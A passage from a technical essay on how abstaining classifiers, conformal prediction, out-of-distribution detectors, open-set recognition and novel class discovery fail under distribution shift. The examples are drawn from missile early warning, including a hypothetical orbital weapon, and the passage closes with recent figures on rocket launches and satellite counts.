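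Zhou and Wang (2026), in *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*, use two standard measures of a classifier that abstains. *Coverage* is the share of inputs it labels, and *selective risk* is the error rate among those labeled inputs. If a classifier labels 800 of 1,000 events and gets 16 wrong, its coverage is 80% and its selective risk is 2%.

How low the risk can go depends on how well the classifier's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Suppose a classifier is right 90% of the time when it has to label everything. If it were always less confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones, it could abstain on the 10% it was least confident about and make no errors. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, measured how far real classifiers fall short of this ideal. Calibration, a common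 adjustment, rescales the confidence scores so that answers given 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. It did little to close the gap because it hardly changes the order of the scores. An *ensemble*, which averages the predictions of several networks, helped more.

They also tested classifiers on artificially corrupted photographs and on cancer scans from a hospital system that had supplied no training data. The classifiers fell further below the ideal on these inputs, and the gap grew as the shift became more severe. High confidence was no longer a reliable sign of an easy input, so abstaining when confidence was low gave less protection.

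### Deferral to a person

When a classifier abstains, it often passes the case to a person, which engineers call *deferral*. Chow's rule still applies if *c* is the person's chance of error plus a penalty for the time they spend. If an officer misjudges 5% of such cases and the time for each review counts as 0.02 errors, the classifier should defer whenever its confidence is below 93%. Hendrickx and colleagues note that deferral can save time if people have to decide only a few cases.

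Deferring to a person assumes that the classifier has low confidence in the cases it would get wrong, and that the person is good at those cases. Distribution shift can break both assumptions. If the classifier labels a new weapon as a satellite with 99% confidence, the officer never sees the event. If the event reaches the officer, a 5% error rate on familiar events is weak evidence of how well the officer will judge this one.

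Shift can also change the officers' workload. Suppose the classifier normally defers 50 of 1,000 daily events, but a degraded sensor makes it less confident, so it defers 500. The officers then have a tenth as much time for each deferred event.

### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* gives each input a set of possible labels, with a guarantee about how often the set includes the right one. A common version has three steps:

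1. Engineers set aside some labelled examples, say 99, that the classifier did not train on. For each, they calculate a score of 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the true class.
2. They sort the scores and choose a cutoff. For a 90% guarantee with 99 examples, the cutoff is the 90th smallest score. Suppose it is 0.7.
3. For a new input, the set includes every class whose score is at most 0.7, which means every class with a probability of at least 30%.

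If the classifier gives a new event 55% for a missile, 40% for a satellite launch and 5% for sunlight, the set contains the missile and the satellite launch. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) builds an abstaining classifier on this method. A simple rule would assign a label only when the set contains exactly one class.

The guarantee requires the new event to be *exchangeable* with the 99 examples, meaning that their order carries no information. The new event's score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. The guarantee holds even with a poor classifier, which produces larger sets.

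Distribution shift breaks exchangeability. If a sensor degrades, the classifier assigns lower probabilities to the true classes, and the prediction sets omit them more often than the guaranteed error rate allows. If the weapon is new, every possible set is wrong because the classifier's labels do not include the correct one.

Even without shift, the guarantee holds only on average across all events. If missiles make up 5% of events, the sets could leave out "missile" every time a missile appears and still contain the correct label for 90% of events.

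Zhou and Wang tested a related guarantee that selective risk will stay under a chosen limit in at least 90% of trials. They simulated six groups of signals. When the calibration and test data included all six groups, the two best methods exceeded the limit in at most 1% of trials. When the methods were calibrated on three groups and tested on the other three, they exceeded it in 9% to 30% of trials.

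Results on real data were mixed. On recordings of machines, holding out some types of machine raised the failure rate from at most 2% to between 18% and 26% for three of the four detectors. Nearly all the failures came from one type, valves. On AI-generated images, new image generators raised the failure rate to at most 6%, still within the promised 10%. The average effect of shift on the failure rate is therefore a poor predictor of the effect of one particular new group.

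Zhou and Wang also tried a stricter threshold, based on the hardest group in the calibration data. In the simulation, this brought failures back within 10%, mainly because the classifier declined to answer more often. At one setting, coverage fell from 62% to 2%.

Some methods correct for shift by giving more weight to old examples that resemble the new data. *Certify or Refuse* (2026) states that these methods require every kind of input to be at most a fixed number of times as common in the new data as in the old. If the limit is 10, a kind that made up 1% of the old data may make up at most 10% of the new. A kind that never appeared in the old data must not appear in the new data, because any multiple of zero is zero.

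A classifier's error rate on a rare weapon is hard to estimate, even when new launches resemble past ones. Suppose a classifier has correctly labelled all 12 observed launches of some missile. It would have about an 11% chance of doing so even if its true error rate were 17%.

### Scores for unfamiliar inputs

OOD detection tries to recognize unfamiliar inputs directly. An input may be unfamiliar because a known class looks different, as when fog blurs a camera's view of a car (*covariate shift*), or because it belongs to a class that was absent from training (*semantic shift*). *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) defines covariate shift as a change in the distribution of inputs, p(x), while the probability of each label given the input, p(y|x), stays the same. Its definition of semantic shift covers any change in p(y|x), not only the arrival of new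 classes.

Covariate shifts often have ordinary causes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) lists blurred cameras, loose sensor mountings, heavier rain than the designers expected, and software that reads Fahrenheit as Celsius. A good warning system should still recognize a missile under such conditions and flag only unknown weapons.

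A typical detector gives each input one score and flags it if the score crosses a threshold. Three scores are common:

- *Maximum softmax probability* is the classifier's confidence. A low value suggests an unfamiliar input.
- *Energy* is −log of the sum of e^(logit) over all classes. A high value suggests an unfamiliar input. Logits of 8, 2 and 1 give the same confidence, 99.7%, as logits of 3, −3 and −4, because softmax depends only on the differences between them. Their energies are −8 and −3, so the second input looks less familiar.
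- *Mahalanobis distance* uses the network's features, the list of numbers from which it calculates the logits. The detector finds the average features μ of each class and a matrix Σ of how much features vary within classes. For an input with features *f*, it calculates (*f* − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(*f* − μ) for the nearest class. Tracking radars use the same formula for their gates, with positions in place of features.

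Researchers usually report a detector's performance as AUROC and FPR@95. AUROC is the chance that a random OOD input gets a higher unfamiliarity score than a random familiar one. It is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guessing. FPR@95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts as familiar when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar inputs. FPR stands for "false positive rate", but a "positive" here is an input accepted as familiar, so in warning terms FPR@95 is a rate of misses.

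### Features the classifier had no reason to learn

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that these scores measure the wrong thing, because a classifier learns features that separate its training classes, and these may be useless for recognizing anything else. The researchers trained a network on pictures of airplanes, cats and trucks, which it classified with about 95% accuracy, and then tested it on pictures of dogs. Training had not required features that separate dogs from cats, so the two overlapped almost completely in the network's features. Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs as unfamiliar with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

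In a similar test, a small network trained only on cars and trucks classified dogs as trucks about as confidently as it classified real trucks, so its confidence could not be used to flag the dogs as unfamiliar.

These networks had only two or three classes to learn, so Li and colleagues also tested networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They ran 14 networks on three sets of unfamiliar images. At the 95% threshold, maximum softmax probability accepted 66.5% of the unfamiliar images on average, and energy and two similar scores accepted over 60%. A language model trained on pairs of sentences from many kinds of text did worse, accepting about 95% of pairs drawn from image captions.

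Suppose a warning system had the 66.5% miss rate and processed 10,000 events a year, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a novel attack each year. It would flag about 500 familiar events a year and catch about a third of novel attacks. Each flag would have about a 1 in 1.5 million chance of being a novel attack.

Confidence scores also flag too many familiar inputs. Some ImageNet photographs contain several objects, so more than one label is reasonable and the network's confidence is rightly low. The detector flags these photographs as unfamiliar, even though the uncertainty is only about which known label to choose. When Li and colleagues tested how well the scores separated these photographs from images of new classes, the AUROC was only about 0.6.

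To see how much of the error came from the features themselves, Li and colleagues trained a simple detector on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, an advantage real detectors do not have. On the hardest set, the detector's error was still over 5%, even with features from the largest network. They call this error irreducible, which is a little too strong, because their detector could draw only straight boundaries between the two groups and a more flexible one might do better.

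A larger part of the error came from irrelevant features. Choosing the most useful features for a particular set of unfamiliar images improved detection with Mahalanobis distance by over 10 percentage points on average. But the best features for one set made detection worse on others, so an engineer would have needed to know what the unfamiliar inputs would look like to choose well.

### Training on examples of the unknown

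*Outlier exposure* shows a classifier what unknown inputs can look like. It adds unrelated examples to the training data and trains the classifier to spread its probability evenly over the known classes when it receives one. Li and colleagues trained a network this way on ten classes of small photographs, using another image collection as the outliers. The network became better at detecting most kinds of new class, but not handwritten digits, which look very different from photographs.

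The remedy reduced accuracy under covariate shift by over 10%. The network had learned to give uncertain predictions for a wide range of odd-looking images, including some of known objects. In missile warning, the same remedy could make a classifier worse at recognizing an ordinary missile through haze.

Another option is to add a class called "unknown". Li and colleagues trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of the unknown class. The network correctly classified bottles and cans as unknown, since they resemble cups, but did badly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. An "unknown" class built from old experimental missiles might therefore catch similar missiles but miss other unfamiliar objects.

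### Why rarity is not enough

Some detectors use a *density model* instead of a classifier. The model estimates p(x), how common an input is among familiar data, and the detector flags rare inputs. But how far an input should change the odds depends on the likelihood ratio, p(x|OOD) ÷ p(x|familiar), and a density model estimates only the denominator. For a weapon that nobody has seen, the numerator is a guess. Suppose a sensor reading occurs in 1 in 10,000 familiar events. If a new weapon would produce it half the time, the reading raises the odds of that weapon 5,000-fold. If the weapon would produce it only once in a million times, the reading lowers the odds to a hundredth of what they were. The density model's estimate is the same in both cases, because the reading is equally rare among familiar events.

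What counts as rare also depends on how finely the model divides the data. Li and colleagues imagine a set of pictures, half dogs and half cats, with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. Each dog breed is then 100 times rarer than each cat breed, so a model that learns the breeds will rate any dog as much more unusual than any cat, even though dogs and cats are equally common.

A better density model can be a worse detector. In one of their examples, familiar readings follow a bell curve centered on 0 and OOD readings follow one centered on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar readings treats both unusually low and unusually high readings as suspicious, and its AUROC is 0.86. A model that wrongly puts the center of the familiar data far below 0 treats only high readings as suspicious. Its AUROC is 0.92, the best possible, but an engineer could choose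 it only by knowing that the OOD readings would be high.

Modern image generators can also fail to flag unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues tested a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from images, on textures it had not trained on. The model often reconstructed the textures accurately, so its reconstruction error did not mark them as unfamiliar. It was much better at flagging photographs of plants and animals.

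### Limits on what a detector can learn

Fang and colleagues proved in 2022 that out-of-distribution (OOD) detection has no general solution. Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026) summarize the result in *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* as showing that OOD detection is not *distribution-free PAC-learnable* in general. A problem is PAC-learnable ("probably approximately correct") if some method, given enough examples, will probably get close to the lowest error possible. "Distribution-free" means that the method does so whatever the data look like.

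The bell curves help show why. Suppose the new weapon's readings might center on either 2 or −2. The familiar data are the same in both cases, so collecting more of them can't show which is true. If the center is 2, a sensible detector flags readings above 1, which catches 84% of the weapon's readings and wrongly flags 16% of familiar ones. If the center is −2, it should flag readings below −1. To guard against both, it has to flag readings above 1 and below −1, which doubles the false flags to 32% of familiar readings.

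The proof does not rule out detectors that rely on assumptions. Jaziri and colleagues say that learning requires either some structure linking the familiar and unfamiliar data or a restricted set of possible rules. Missile warning has some such structure, because physics limits what a weapon can do. For example, any weapon that a rocket lifts into space needs a hot motor. A satellite launch needs one too, so detecting a hot motor narrows the possibilities but doesn't show whether the rocket is carrying a weapon or a satellite.

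Jaziri and colleagues also prove that when a detector reduces each input to one score, different kinds of shift can produce exactly the same scores, and then no threshold can tell them apart. For instance, if the score is the distance from an average, an unusually bright object can score the same as an unusually dim one. In their tests, standard detectors separated familiar from unfamiliar images well but were much worse at telling one kind of unfamiliar image from another.

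Their own method, DISC, records several measurements while a diffusion model removes noise from an image. They report that it matches or beats leading detectors and can classify the type of shift. This would be useful in early warning, where a dirty sensor and a new weapon call for very different responses. But they chose the types of shift in their tests, and a new weapon might not fit any of them.

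### Larger models and ensembles

Defenders of OOD detection can point to steady progress on benchmarks. Large networks trained on varied data learn more features, including some their immediate task does not require. *COOkeD* (Humblot-Renaux, Franchi and colleagues, 2025) averages the probabilities from an ordinary classifier, from CLIP and from a simple classifier trained on CLIP's features. CLIP is a model trained on images and their captions, and it can classify a picture by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a cat".

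The table gives AUROC as a percentage for networks trained on ImageNet. SCALE and CombOOD are two of the strongest earlier detectors in the comparison. In the last column, the familiar images also include corrupted, restyled and harder pictures of known classes.

| Detector | New classes similar to known ones | Very different new classes | Average | Average when known classes also look different |
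|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 76.0 | 85.2 | 80.6 | 66.6 |
| SCALE | 81.4 | 96.5 | 88.9 | 76.8 |
| CombOOD | 95.2 | 90.2 | 92.7 | not reported |
| COOkeD with a larger CLIP model | 81.7 | 95.2 | 88.5 | 75.4 |

These are large improvements over plain confidence. But SCALE and COOkeD each lose 12 to 13 points when known classes look different, so they partly detect changes in appearance rather than new classes. COOkeD's clearest advantage is in naming known objects, which it did correctly 74% of the time on the same mix of images, against 54% for the ordinary classifier.

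A pre-trained model may also do well because its training data included the supposedly unknown classes. Li and colleagues compared 54 networks and found that performance jumped sharply for some that had been trained on a larger version of ImageNet, the source of the test's new classes. Those networks' scores partly reflected earlier exposure to the classes. They would not have that advantage with a secret weapon, because no one's training data would include it.

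General knowledge of photographs is less useful for specialized sensors. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tested CLIP on satellite pictures of 19 types of land use. CLIP alone classified 70% of them correctly, while a small network trained for the task classified more than 99% correctly. CLIP was also much worse at detecting new types of land use. A model for infrared warning would probably need extensive training on infrared warning data, which governments mostly keep secret.

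Ensembles have a related limit. Their members tend to disagree where training data are scarce, which can reveal an unfamiliar input. Li and colleagues point out that this kind of uncertainty shrinks as familiar data accumulate, even though unfamiliar inputs still exist. In their test of a similar method, which tracks uncertainty about the network's settings, detection of unfamiliar inputs got worse as the training data grew. Training on decades of satellite launches might therefore make every member of an ensemble confident about a weapon that resembles a satellite launch.

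### Both failures in a warning classifier

In this hypothetical example with invented numbers, a classifier sorts infrared events into missiles, satellite launches and sunlight based on exhaust brightness, burn length and final speed.

Suppose a country launches a new orbital weapon on an ordinary space rocket. The logits are 9 for a satellite launch, 3 for a missile and −2 for sunlight, so the classifier is 99.8% confident that it is a satellite launch. Under Chow's rule, it would not abstain even if the penalty for abstaining were only 0.01. All three features are normal for a satellite launch, so the energy and the Mahalanobis distance are normal too. The weapon will differ from a satellite later, when it brakes to leave orbit. But the classifier does not measure braking, which did not help to separate the three training classes. Similarly, the network trained on cats had no features for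 recognizing dogs.

Next, a familiar missile launches while a degraded sensor makes its exhaust look 20% dimmer. If brightness normally varies by 5%, the reading is four standard deviations too low and adds 16 to the squared Mahalanobis distance. That exceeds 11.34, the usual 99% threshold for three measurements, so the classifier rejects the missile as unfamiliar. If operators treat unfamiliar events as artefacts, they miss a real missile of a known type. If they treat them as possible new weapons, every launch raises an alarm until someone repairs the sensor.

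Operators would have a good clue that a sensor had degraded, because it would dim every event, including launches they already knew about. They would not have this clue if the dimming came from thin cloud over a single launch site.

Engineers could also train the classifier on artificially dimmed missiles until it learned to ignore brightness. It would then recognize the familiar missile through cloud or a dirty lens, but it would also accept a new weapon whose main difference was a dimmer exhaust.

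## Open-set recognition and novel class discovery

An out-of-distribution detector only decides whether an event is unfamiliar. *Open-set recognition* takes one event at a time and either assigns it to a known class or marks it as unknown. *Novel class discovery* sorts a collection of unlabelled events into new classes. A warning system could use both, but discovery needs several examples of a new weapon, and the first launch provides only one.

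### What each task assumes

Open-set recognition overlaps heavily with OOD detection. Li, Kang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* that unknown inputs in open-set recognition usually resemble the training data in style, while those in OOD detection vary much more. A new type of aircraft photographed in the usual way is a typical open-set problem. The classifier must also keep identifying the known types correctly.

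Novel class discovery makes stronger assumptions. *A Practical Approach to Novel Class Discovery in Tabular Data* (2023) describes a setup with a labelled set of known classes and an unlabelled set that contains only new ones. Someone must therefore already have removed every event that belongs to a known class from the unlabelled set. The new classes must also be related to the known ones.

The known classes help because there are many ways to group the same data. An algorithm could sort rocket launches by country, size or payload, and nothing in the unlabelled data shows which grouping matters. According to the survey *Novel Class Discovery* (2023), ordinary clustering is sometimes good enough, but discovery methods try to improve on it by using the known classes to learn what a class looks like.

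Two other tasks relax these assumptions. In *generalized category discovery*, the unlabelled collection mixes known and new classes. *Learning to Discover and Detect Objects* (2022) addresses a version of this task in photographs, and reports that a network trained only to find labelled objects tends to assign new objects to known classes. In *online category discovery*, inputs arrive one at a time, and the system must assign each to a class immediately.

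| Task | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Open-set recognition | One event | A known class or "unknown" |
| Online category discovery | A stream of events, one at a time | A known class or a numbered new group |
| Generalized category discovery | A collection of known and new classes | Known classes and numbered new groups |
| Novel class discovery | A collection of new classes only | Numbered new groups |

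### How OpenMax makes room for the unknown

Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, replaced softmax with OpenMax, which adds an "unknown" class. The method starts from an ordinary trained classifier and has five steps:

1. For each class, engineers average the logits of the training examples that the classifier got right. This gives a typical pattern of scores for the class.
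2. They measure how far each of those examples is from the average and fit a curve to the largest distances (the top 20 in Bendale and Boult's main experiments). The curve is a Weibull distribution, which statisticians use for extreme values.
3. When a new event arrives, OpenMax measures its distance *d* from the averages of the highest-scoring classes. For distances above τ, the curve gives the probability that the event is too far away to belong to the class, *w* = 1 − e^(−((*d* − τ) ÷ λ)^κ), where τ, λ and κ come from the fit.
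4. OpenMax removes the fraction *w* from the logit of the top class, and smaller fractions from lower-ranked classes. It gives the total to "unknown".
5. It applies softmax to the new logits. It rejects the event if "unknown" comes first or if the winning probability is below a set minimum.

(One line of the published algorithm has the exponential where the text calls for 1 minus the exponential. Taken literally, it would penalize typical events instead of distant ones.)

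Take the same logits as in the earlier example of an orbital weapon: 9 for a satellite launch, 3 for a missile and −2 for sunlight. Let τ = 4, λ = 2 and κ = 2, and suppose for simplicity that OpenMax changes only the top score:

| Distance from the average satellite launch | *w* | New satellite logit | "Unknown" logit | Probability of "unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2 | 1% | 8.9 | 0.1 | Under 0.1% |
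| 5.2 | 30% | 6.3 | 2.7 | 3% |
| 6.5 | 79% | 1.9 | 7.1 | 98% |

Plain softmax would assign a 99.8% probability to a satellite launch in all three cases. OpenMax corrects this only if the event's scores are unusual for a satellite launch. An orbital weapon to which the classifier gives the same scores as a satellite launch would be in the first row.

Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on 80,000 images, including 15,000 from unseen classes and 15,000 artificial patterns designed to fool a network. It handled 3,450 more images correctly (about 4% of the total) than softmax with the best confidence threshold. But they found that it would probably not reject an unknown class that differs only slightly from a known one, such as another species of shark.

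The method also needs a fair amount of data. A missile type with only 12 observed launches can't supply the 20 distances needed for the fit. To set the thresholds, engineers need some unfamiliar examples as well, and Bendale and Boult acknowledge that no such sample can represent everything unknown.

### Better classifiers are usually better at rejection

After OpenMax, researchers proposed many methods that were more elaborate. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) found in *Open-Set Recognition* that much of the improvement could come from training the underlying classifier better. They trained three methods on some of the classes in standard image collections and tested them on the rest. Accuracy on the known classes and AUROC for spotting new ones had a correlation of 0.95.

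On a test with 20 known and 180 new classes, an ordinary classifier's AUROC rose from 57.7% to 83.0% when it was trained for longer on more varied versions of the images and its highest logit was used as a familiarity score. The best earlier specialized method had scored 79.3%. When a leading specialized method was given the same improved training, its average advantage over the ordinary classifier almost disappeared.

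One explanation is that more accurate classifiers tend to have better-calibrated confidence, so low confidence is a better sign of a new class. This is plausible but incomplete, because calibration concerns only the known classes.

Later work supports the trend but not a fixed link between accuracy and AUROC. *Effects of Common Regularization Techniques on Open-Set Recognition* (2024) compared ways of preventing a network from memorizing its training data. Among networks that were all about 66% accurate, AUROC differed by 10 percentage points. Label smoothing, which trains a network to aim for slightly less than full confidence, gave the highest AUROC, and training on blends of two images gave the lowest.

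*SmoothOperator* (Bahavan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) attributes the 2021 result to the training procedure and argues that the learned features matter most. The aim is for each known class to occupy a small, well-separated region, leaving the rest of the space for unknowns. The method applies more smoothing to examples that are far from other classes and less to those that are close to another class. It generally improved AUROC for the four training methods tested, by up to 4.7%.

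Vaze and colleagues also showed that the similarity of the new classes to the known ones matters much more than their number. Increasing the number of randomly chosen new classes from 1,000 to 10,000 lowered AUROC by only about 0.6 points. Replacing 1,000 dissimilar classes with 1,000 similar ones lowered it by 5 to 6 points. On photographs of aircraft, a classifier trained on 50 types scored 90.7% when the new types looked different from the known ones and 82.3% when they looked more alike. A weapon on an ordinary space rocket is likely to be one of the harder cases.

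### Tests on radar data

The standard collection of radar images for this work is MSTAR, which shows ten military vehicles. In one experiment, researchers trained a network on nine of them, including tanks, armored personnel carriers, a bulldozer and a truck, and held out the ZSU-23-4, a tracked anti-aircraft gun. The ZSU-23-4 was fairly similar to the known vehicles, since several of them also had tracks and turrets and the same radar had imaged all ten.

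An ordinary network with no option for the tenth vehicle, the ZSU-23-4, mislabelled every image of it but still got 87.5% of the whole test set right. The researchers then blended features of the known vehicles to create examples of an unknown one. With these, the network recognized 45% of the ZSU-23-4 images as unknown, but its overall accuracy fell to 86.5%. Making each known class more compact raised the share of ZSU-23-4 images recognized as unknown to 77% and overall accuracy to 87.7%, though the network made more mistakes on known vehicles. A final change to the training raised overall accuracy to 90.3%.

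Overall accuracy is a poor guide here, because it differed by only 0.2 points between a network that missed every unknown vehicle and one that caught 77% of them. The researchers could also compare their invented examples with real images of the ZSU-23-4, which nobody could do for a secret weapon.

*ATRNet-STAR* (2025) warns that results under MSTAR's ideal conditions cannot show that radar recognition is solved. Averages may also hide complete failure on one type of target. *Proportional Similarity-Based Openmax Classifier for Open Set Recognition in SAR Images* analyzes cases where OpenMax always misclassifies a particular known or unknown target in radar images.

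A range profile is simpler than a radar image and records how strongly a target reflects at each distance along the radar's line of sight. In *JointHRRP-Net*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) simulated the profiles of 12 aircraft under noise and jamming, using nine as known classes and holding out three. They did not select the three for their similarity to the other nine. With OpenMax, their network accepted 99.75% of the known aircraft and was 96.29% accurate on known classes. Its AUROC for separating known from unknown aircraft was 90.53%.

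These are good scores, but they do not show what share of unknown aircraft the network rejected. A rough estimate is possible if the familiarity scores of known and unknown aircraft follow two bell curves of equal width. An AUROC of 90.53% then puts the centers 1.86 standard deviations apart. A threshold that accepts 99.75% of known aircraft is 2.81 standard deviations below their center, so it would reject only about 17% of unknown aircraft. Lowering the acceptance rate for known aircraft to 95% would raise that to about 58%. Real scores may not be bell-shaped, but a network that accepts nearly all known aircraft probably accepts many unknown ones too.

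### Discovering classes from pairs

Hsu, Lv and Kira (2017), in *Learning to cluster in order to transfer across domains and tasks*, developed a discovery method that learns what it means for two inputs to belong to the same class:

1. Take the labelled examples in pairs and mark each pair "same class" or "different class". The names of the classes are no longer needed.
2. Train a network to predict that mark from the two inputs.
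3. Apply the network to every pair of unlabelled inputs.
4. Train a second network to assign each unlabelled input to a group. The training penalizes it for separating pairs marked "same" and for giving similar assignments to pairs marked "different".

In one experiment, Hsu and colleagues trained the first network on 964 handwritten characters and used the method to group characters from 20 other alphabets. There were 20 drawings of each character.

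The first network marks some pairs wrongly, so the second needs enough correctly marked pairs to outweigh the errors. A collection of *n* events contains *n*(*n* − 1) ÷ 2 pairs, so 100 events give 4,950. If 5% of the marks are wrong, there are about 250 errors, but each event is in 99 pairs, most of them marked correctly. With three events there are only three pairs. A single error could leave A and B marked as the same, B and C as the same, and A and C as different, with no other pairs to resolve the contradiction.

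In *AutoNovel*, Han, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021) first trained the network to predict how far each image had been rotated, using all the images but no class labels. This taught it general features and reduced its bias toward known classes. They then marked two unlabelled images as the same class if the same five features were strongest in both.

AutoNovel also requires the number of new classes, because its network has one output for each. If engineers don't know the number, they can estimate it by hiding the labels of some known classes, mixing those examples into the unlabelled collection and trying different numbers of groups. They choose the number that best recovers the hidden classes while also giving clear groups in the rest of the data. This works only if the new classes are about as distinct from one another as the known ones are. If two new types of missile differ much less than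 any two known types, the method will probably count them as one class.

Researchers have tested class discovery mostly on photographs and other everyday data. *Incremental Learning-Based Open-Set Classification of Unknown UAVs via RF Signal Semantics* (2026) comes closer to early warning, though it uses drones' radio signals rather than radar echoes. Its open-set classifier first rejects unfamiliar signals, and a clustering program then groups the rejected signals into possible new types of drone.

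The program keeps a group only if its size is within set limits and its purity is high enough. Purity normally means the share of a group that belongs to its most common true class, so calculating it requires knowing the true classes. The minimum size sensibly rejects stray signals, but a minimum of ten would also prevent the first nine examples of a new drone from forming a candidate class.

### The first launch of an orbital weapon

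Suppose a country launches an orbital weapon for the first time, and the warning system measures enough of the flight to detect something odd. Open-set recognition can mark the event as unknown, so an officer will look at it. But a failed satellite launch, a new spaceplane or a faulty sensor could also produce this result. The classifier has determined only that the event does not fit the known classes, so it cannot report an attack.

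Novel class discovery cannot help after only one event of a new kind, because it works by comparing pairs of events. A single event also gives no information about how much the new class varies. The usual estimate of variance divides by *n* − 1, which is zero for one example. If engineers assumed that the new weapon varies about as much as known missiles do, online discovery could open a new group immediately. But the label "new group 1" would mean no more than "unknown" until a second event matched the first.

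If the country tests the weapon several times before using it, novel class discovery has more examples to group. The eight Soviet orbital tests of 1966 and 1967 make 28 pairs of tests, but the four that apparently succeeded make only six. A discovery algorithm might have grouped the failures separately or with failed satellite launches.

Even a perfect grouping would not have identified the weapon. Hsu and colleagues note that their method labels the classes only with arbitrary numbers, so a person has to work out what each group is. In 1967 American officials disagreed about the purpose of the Soviet flights, not about whether they belonged together, and a clustering program could not have determined that purpose.

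An attacker could skip the tests and fire many weapons at once. At one launch every two minutes, there would be six launches and 15 pairs within ten minutes. A program might then find the new class during the attack, but officers would hardly need the program's finding, because so many launches would already be strong evidence of an attack.

### Physical descriptions and simulated examples

The single-event limit applies to systems that learn a new class only from examples of it. A system with other knowledge might infer from one flight what an object does. In *zero-shot learning*, for example, engineers give a classifier a description of a class it has never seen, and the classifier recognizes members of the class by matching them to the description. For an orbital weapon, the description might be "enters low orbit, brakes before completing one revolution and comes down on a military target".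 Han and colleagues distinguish zero-shot learning from discovery because it needs extra information about the new class.

Such a description could provide strong evidence. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1 in 10,000 launches into orbit is an attack, that the weapon always brakes before completing a revolution, and that 1 in 1,000 peaceful flights does the same. An early braking burn then raises the chance of an attack from 0.01% to about 9%. Suppose also that the weapon always aims within a few kilometers of a command center, and that only 1 in 10,000 peaceful early returns has a predicted landing point that close to one. Predicting such a landing point after an early burn then raises the chance of an attack to about 99.9%.

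The objection is right that one event can be enough. Missile warning systems already predict where a missile will land without needing to know its exact type. The difficulty with the orbital weapon is that the evidence appears only about three minutes before impact.

Engineers could also simulate the weapon and train a classifier on the results, but simulated radar data can differ noticeably from real data. *Knowledge-Informed Neural Network for Complex-Valued SAR Image Recognition* (2025) uses SAMPLE, a collection of real and simulated radar images of ten types of military vehicle. The real and simulated images differ enough that the paper uses them to test how well a classifier copes with unfamiliar data. Engineers can measure and photograph these vehicles and check each simulation against a real image. For a foreign weapon that has never flown, they would have to guess the shape, materials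 and flight path, and would have no real data to correct the guess.

Simulation and written descriptions can only cover a weapon that somebody has already thought of. American analysts described the Soviet orbital weapon more than three years before its first orbital test, so engineers with modern tools could have prepared a classifier for it in time.

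## More rockets and satellites: when the normal background changes

Engineers fit a warning filter to past harmless traffic, so it goes out of date as the traffic changes. Since 2015 the number of rockets launched toward orbit each year has almost quadrupled, and some are new types flying from new places. A filter fitted to the old traffic will flag more harmless launches. If engineers refit it to the new traffic, it will accept a wider range of launches as normal, which may include a weapon launched like a satellite.

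### Launches, satellites and re-entries

There were fewer than 90 attempts to reach orbit worldwide in 2015. An older copy of Jonathan's Space Pages, kept by the astronomer Jonathan McDowell, lists 263 for 2024, and the site's *Satellite statistics* lists a record 329 for 2025. Growth may have paused since. At least 260 launches had reached orbit by November 22, 2026, according to the numbering in the site's *Xingwang Statistics* (2026), compared with 269 by the same date in 2025.

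Satellites have multiplied faster than launches because each rocket carries more of them. Fewer than 2,000 were working in 2019, according to Critical Comms' *Orbital traffic surges, as 13,000 active satellites recorded*. On November 26, 2026, Jonathan's Space Pages counted 17,316, of which 11,177, or 65%, belonged to SpaceX's Starlink internet network. The two large Chinese networks still make up only about 3% of the total. Guowang, which Jonathan's Space Pages (2026) lists as Xingwang, had 282 working satellites in November, and Qianfan had 217 in August, according to the same source. But six Chinese networks are expected to have 50,730 satellites once complete, according to China in Space's *China's Mega-Constellations Mega-Article*.

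More objects are also re-entering the atmosphere. The European Space Agency (ESA, 2026) counted 1,200 intact objects that re-entered in 2025, or about 3.3 a day.

Frequent launches are not entirely new. The Soviet Union alone launched 99 rockets in 1982, according to Charter97 (2026). But the countries launching the most rockets have changed. Russia made only 17 launches in 2025, while the United States made 181 attempts and China 91. Payload's *2025 Orbital Launch Attempts by Country* shows that one type of rocket, SpaceX's Falcon 9, made 165 attempts, half of the world's total.

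The other half is more varied. Jonathan's Space Report (2026) recorded the first flights of three rockets within three weeks of December 2025. Two were Chinese rockets with first stages designed to land, and the third was a South Korean rocket that crashed about a minute after launching from Brazil. In September 2026 the German company Isar Aerospace became the first European commercial space company to put satellites into orbit, according to nonproliferation.eu. Its launch pad is on Andøya, the island from which the Norwegian research rocket flew in 1995.

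The November issue of Jonathan's Space Report (2026) lists a Chinese launch on October 21, probably from a ship off the port of Rizhao. Two days later, another Chinese rocket put a satellite into an orbit inclined at 142 degrees, so the rocket flew roughly west, whereas most fly east.

### What the sensors detect

SI 534-16, the American warning instruction that Hayes reviews, counts both space launches and re-entering objects as "missile events". It also sorts domestic and cooperative launches by how likely the sensors are to detect them and whether they could require a report. Research rockets are in a category for launches whose detection is "not expected but possible".

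The extra space launches add little to what infrared satellites detect. The increase from 90 to 329 a year amounts to about two more launches every three days. By comparison, Hayes cites a figure of 6 to 20 missiles in an uneventful shift at the Buckley control station, and in a war hundreds may fly in a day. American crews also know about many of the space launches in advance, since over half are from the United States.

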